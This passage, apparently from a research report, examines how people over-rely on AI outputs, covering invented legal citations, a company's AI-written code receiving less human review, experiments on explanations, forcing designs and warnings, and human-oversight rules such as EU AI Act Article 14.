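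Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* doesn't count all the filings people write with AI, so it can't be used alone to calculate how often those filings contain invented material. Charlotin describes the database as mainly covering decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it doesn't include every false citation. It recorded 1,273 cases in the first nine months of 2026. If people made a million filings with AI's help in that time, courts caught invented material in about 0.13% of them. If they made 100,000, the figure would be 1.3%. Nobody knows which total is closer, or how much invented material the courts missed.

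The database gained 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. It gained 117 in the fourth quarter up to late November, though some later additions may belong to that period. Lawyers probably used AI more over the same period. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law students working at firms in the summer of 2026 had used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. The total number of uses is unknown, but if use rose while cases fell, the chance that any one use led to a recorded case must have fallen.

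Charlotin credits better models and tools for most of the decline, and told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". He may well be right about invented citations, but a better model can reduce the count without making anyone check more carefully, because there are fewer inventions to miss. People who rely on it just as heavily would still be exposed to its remaining mistakes, which, Hicks points out, include arguments that quietly hurt the client. A court can easily establish that a case doesn't exist, but it may never notice that a lawyer left out the client's best argument because the AI did.

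### Code that fewer people read

Software companies record who wrote each change to a program, who reviewed it and whether someone later undid it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of accepted pull requests per engineer. By April 2026 the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of all pull requests as written by AI.

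The increase seems to reflect real work, since the changes became larger and a greater share of them were new features and repairs. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so its exact contribution is uncertain. He and his colleagues estimate that AI multiplied output by between about 1.5 and 2.09.

The number of pull requests grew much faster than the number of reviewers, so the company began using automated reviewers to fill the gap.

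| Share of pull requests | Early in the period | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by software | about 19% | about 84% |

People reviewed more code over this period, even though they reviewed a smaller share of it, because for every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 by April 2026. Based on the shares in the table, the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, and the number that no second person reviewed rose about ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

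If a developer asks an AI for a change, doesn't read it and lets another program approve it, the AI is acting directly on the software, even though a person's name is on the work. How often this happened is unknown, because the records don't show whether developers read their own changes before submitting them. They also don't show how carefully reviewers read the changes. The typical reviewer left about as many comments each month as before but approved roughly twice as many changes without comment. Those reviewers may have found no problems or may not have read closely, and the very high approval rates for coding agents are ambiguous in the same way.

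The share of changes that someone later reversed did not rise. Developers were also no more likely to submit a repair than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. These findings are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and they would be hard to explain if AI-written code often failed in obvious ways and people approved it blindly.

But somebody has to notice a fault before reversing the change that caused it, and faults that make a program insecure or hard to maintain may take years to appear. The company may also have used AI more for safer changes. He and colleagues had no records of defects or service failures, so the most important outcomes are missing. The company was unusually favourable to AI and set no limit on spending, so its results may not be typical.

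### Comparing the records with the laboratory

In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people followed a wrong chatbot 73% of the time when they consulted it. Severe reality distortion potential appeared in fewer than 0.1% of conversations with Claude. The two figures seem to describe different worlds, but they have different denominators. The experiments measured what people do once the AI is wrong, whereas the records cover every use, including all those in which it was right. For ordinary errors, the relationship is roughly:

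recorded errors per use = chance that the output is wrong × chance that the person accepts it × chance that someone records the result

Suppose a chatbot is wrong in 4% of its answers, people accept 75% of the wrong ones, and one accepted error in 50 leaves a trace researchers can find. The recorded rate is then 0.04 × 0.75 × 0.02, or 0.06%. People could therefore be as uncritical as they were in the laboratory, and the recorded rate would still be below one in 1,000. The rate would also fall if the chatbot improved or if fewer people reported its mistakes, even if people accepted wrong answers just as often.

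The Allegheny records come closest to the laboratory measure, the share of wrong recommendations that people follow, because the software fault shows what staff did when the recommendation was wrong. Staff followed the recommendation in 57% of the wrongly marked cases. That is lower than the 73% for puzzles and the 65% of wrong instructions that Skitka's students followed, but far closer to them than to 0.1%. The 57% may overstate over-reliance, since some of those families may have needed an investigation for reasons that the score didn't cover.

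Knowledge and incentives explain some of the remaining differences. Hotline workers had the caller's account and the family's history, while people answering the film questions had nothing to check the AI against. Judges had strong reasons to reject lenient advice. The people who filed invented citations had a strong reason to check them but didn't, perhaps because many had no lawyer and did not know that a chatbot could make up a case.

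Faults like the one in Allegheny County could provide many more such measurements. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that such technical errors are not unusual, but that organisations rarely admit to them. An agency or company that discovered its system had given wrong advice for a month could compare how people responded to the wrong advice and to the right advice, without planting any errors.

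## Tests of ways to reduce over-reliance

A remedy for over-reliance can make people reject too many right answers. The clerk who marks lease clauses accepts 76 of the tool's right answers and 14 of its wrong ones, and scores 82 out of 100. If a warning made him reject 7 of those wrong answers but also 8 of the right ones, his score would fall to 81. A fair test therefore has to count both the right and the wrong answers that people reject because of the remedy.

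Experiments on remedies also help show why people over-rely, because each remedy assumes a different cause. Explanations should help if people can't see how the AI reached its answer. Warnings should help if people don't realise that it makes mistakes. Asking people to answer before they see the AI's answer should help if they could solve the problem but don't try. Raees and Papangelis reviewed experiments and found that attempts to improve reliance helped in seven, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. Nearly all the experiments used novices, so the results may not apply to professionals.

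### Explanations

Explanations are meant to help people notice when an AI's reasons are bad. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,626 people on three tasks. Participants judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative, did the same with book reviews, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The researchers picked questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence level. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words that supported the answer.

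On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation of the answer reached 88%. On the other two tasks, explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy, even when a person had written them. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explanations led people to accept more of the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong, which raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

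People could become noticeably worse at catching the AI's mistakes without any change in their overall accuracy. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 reviews in each set and wrong on eight, so a gain of one percentage point in accuracy on the 42 offsets a loss of about five points on the eight.

On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues point out that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews without help. Participants also learned after each review whether they had been right, so they may have come to rely on the AI less. The researchers also tried showing participants the case against the AI's answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. Participants then agreed with the AI less often on those questions, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

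Explanations help more when they make an answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) ran five studies in which 731 people looked for the true exit from a maze. The AI suggested one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. Some people saw its route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so they could find the mistake by following the line. Others got the route as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right", which took more work to check.

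Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made the AI's answers easier to check. This supports the view that people over-rely to save effort, since showing the same maze route differently should matter little to someone who simply believes the AI. People can also confirm a correct answer by seeing that the route avoids every wall, so this kind of explanation shouldn't make them reject good advice. The explanations in these studies always showed exactly where the AI had gone wrong, but a chatbot's written reasons may skip the step that contains the mistake.

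*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the explanation. For example, a tenant can easily check a chatbot's summary of a lease if it quotes the break clause and gives the page number. But if the chatbot gives three sensible reasons why the rent is fair, its answer is still hard to verify, because the tenant would have to check the reasons.

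Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations can also lead people to give up right answers in *Unveiling the hidden layer*. They asked 200 people whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants could change their first answer after seeing the AI's, and about half of them also saw which features of the car had most affected the AI's answer. The AI was wrong half the time. On average, people switched from a right answer to a wrong one on 1.0 of the 12 cars and from wrong to right on 0.6, so seeing the AI's answers made them slightly less accurate overall.

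The paper argues that explanations have two opposite effects. With other attitudes held constant, people who found the AI's reasoning clearer made fewer harmful switches. But they also trusted the AI's ability more and held it more responsible for the result, and both attitudes were associated with more harmful switches. Overall, people who found the AI clearer made slightly more harmful switches.

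Some explanations may well mislead people this way, but the evidence is weak. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations but not the attitudes. Participants reported their attitudes after the task, when those who had followed the AI had a reason to rate it well. Receiving an explanation had a correlation of only 0.105 with harmful switches, which could be due to chance in a group of this size, and 0.039 with helpful switches.

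### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Someone who has already worked on a problem has something to compare with the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this idea and two others. They call all three "cognitive forcing functions" because they push people to think at the moment of decision. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a substitute with a similar flavour but less carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

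In one forcing design, people chose first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's. In another, they saw the AI's suggestion only if they clicked a button. In the third, they waited 30 seconds for it. The researchers compared these designs with ordinary ones that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately. The table covers the choice of which ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing designs |
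|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right choice on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points, but people using them were still right much less often than people who had never seen the AI's wrong suggestion. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a delay. Everyone in the car experiment answered first and many still gave up right answers, so answering first doesn't always prevent over-reliance.

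Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the forcing designs also made people reject good advice. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, and people's accuracy on those rose from 8% to 27%. If they had done as well on the rest as under the ordinary designs, overall accuracy would have risen by almost five points, but it rose by only one. People must therefore have been right about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 72% under the ordinary designs. This estimate is rough because it is based on rounded and adjusted averages. The trade-off might suit a hospital, where one missed error can do more harm than several needless disagreements, but a shop would have less reason to accept it.

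Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, but not more difficult. When the AI's suggestions were wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Asked whether they would like to use the system often, people who say they enjoy hard thinking gave the forcing designs 3.44 out of 5, compared with 3.75 for the ordinary designs. Other participants showed no such preference.

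People who enjoy thinking also seemed to gain more. When the AI was wrong, their rate of fully correct answers, including the best replacement, rose from 2% to 11%. Other people's rate rose from 3% to 6%, an increase that could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues worry that forcing designs could therefore widen the gap between the two groups. However, both groups improved by a similar amount at the simpler task of finding the right ingredient to remove.

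A company that lets customers choose will find it hard to keep a design they dislike. A 30-second wait before each of the clerk's 100 clauses would also add 50 minutes to the work. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision, for example when the AI is uncertain. Using it only when the AI is uncertain would save time but miss the mistakes the AI makes with confidence.

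### Warnings

Adding a warning takes almost no effort. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute tested whether a warning works, again using their invented disease. As before, people classified tissue samples first with an AI that was always wrong on one type, and then without the AI.

In Experiment 1, some of the 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and others read nothing about its accuracy. Experiments 2 and 3 used a general warning that AI systems are "not infallible, they can also be biased and make erroneous recommendations". Participants who saw a warning saw it before they started. The table gives participants' error rates on the type of sample the AI always got wrong.

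| | With the AI | Afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: no accuracy figure | 29% | 19% |
| Experiment 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| Experiment 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| Experiment 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| Experiment 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Experiment 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| Experiment 3: general warning, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

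The same general warning nearly halved errors in Experiment 2 but barely reduced them in Experiment 3, where people with the AI made about eight times as many errors as people without it. Across both experiments, people made errors on an average of about 24% of these samples with the warning and 32% without it. The two descriptions in Experiment 1 mean the same thing. The one that stressed errors did better, but the difference could be due to chance.

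Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning in Experiment 3 still protected people after they lost the AI, because the warned group then did not differ significantly from the group that had never used it. But the warned group did not differ significantly from the unwarned group either, so the results are compatible with both a useful lasting effect and almost none.

More than four-fifths of the unwarned participants in Experiments 2 and 3 said they had noticed the AI making errors, and their average estimates of the error rate were close to the true 17%. But people can know that some answers are wrong without knowing which ones to check, and these participants still followed some of the AI's wrong advice, as did Skitka's students and the doctors who had taken an AI course.

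The warnings did not noticeably increase errors on samples that the AI got right, but this was a weak test of whether warnings make people reject good advice, because people could do the task almost perfectly alone and so could see when the AI was right. On a harder task, a general warning might make people doubt the AI's right and wrong answers equally. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

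### Pointing to a problem without solving it

An AI can also tell people which decisions are important and leave the decisions to them. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues tested this with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held official master titles. In some games, an AI told players the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it flagged the same moments as important but did not suggest a move. In the rest, players had no help.

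Players chose better moves when the AI gave them the answer, but on the moves that followed, they made more mistakes and took longer to decide. When the AI only flagged that a position mattered, their immediate move improved less, but they also did better on the moves after it. Both kinds of help were better overall than none. These results fit an explanation of over-reliance based on attention and effort, because players who saw only a flag had to work out the move themselves and were then better prepared for the next position.

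Flags helped expert players most, giving them more than 70% of the benefit they would have got from being told the move. Similarly, a housing lawyer who is told that clause 14 deserves a second look can probably see why, while a tenant may reread it and find nothing wrong.

The AI's chess advice was extremely accurate, so the experiment could not show whether flags make people less likely to accept wrong advice. A flag that recommends nothing can't lead someone to accept a wrong recommendation or reject a good one. But it can still lead to omission errors, because people who trust the flags may relax when there isn't one, as Skitka's students did when their aid failed to announce an event. Testing for this would require an AI that sometimes failed to flag a critical position. Flags also work only when people have time to decide what to do, as Poulidis and colleagues note, so a pilot about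 to collide with another aircraft needs an instruction instead.

### Human oversight in law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI, such as systems that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Under Article 14, companies must design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output and override it. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. For most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

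The Act originally set a starting date of August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and August 2027 for AI built into products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. There has therefore been little chance to learn how Article 14 works in practice.

Making overseers aware of automation bias is similar to Vicente and Matute's general warning, which had a large effect in one experiment and almost none in the other. Skitka's pairs, who worked side by side, missed as many events as people working alone. The rule about two people may do better if the second person looks at the evidence and not only at the first person's approval.

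Ben Green, an American researcher on technology and public policy, reviewed 41 such policies in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). Green argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect, and that the policies then do harm by making flawed systems look safe enough to use. In Green's view, they also let agencies and software companies shift the blame for a system's mistakes to the employee who was supposed to catch them.

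Much of the evidence supports Green's claim about ability, though overseers fail for two different reasons. Some don't know enough to find the error, like the people who checked emissions figures without understanding the reporting rules. Others could find it on their own but miss it when they can see an AI's answer. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, people were wrong on 4% of the critical samples without the AI and on about a third of them with it. So even when a law requires a competent overseer, seeing the AI's answer can make that person much worse at finding errors.

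One reply is that people's ability to reject wrong AI answers depends on the design of the work, which people can change and test. Highlighted routes helped people in the maze studies, and forcing designs made people more than three times as likely to choose the right ingredient despite a wrong suggestion. Rewards combined with feedback also helped people reject wrong answers to puzzles, and access to case records probably helped child-welfare staff in Allegheny County reject some of the wrong scores.

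An agency could also test its own overseers by mixing wrong recommendations with right ones in a set of closed cases and counting how many of each they reject. Suppose it plants 100 of each. If the overseers reject 40 of the wrong ones and 35 of the right ones, they can hardly tell them apart, and their oversight adds little except delay. If they reject 40 of the wrong ones but only 5 of the right ones, they miss most errors but still provide real protection. Airports test security screeners in a similar way, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags.

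Green would accept much of this reply, because he wants agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works. The remaining disagreement is about timing, because Green would require that evidence, and a public review of it, before an agency could use the algorithm at all. Article 14 requires companies to make effective oversight possible, but sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.
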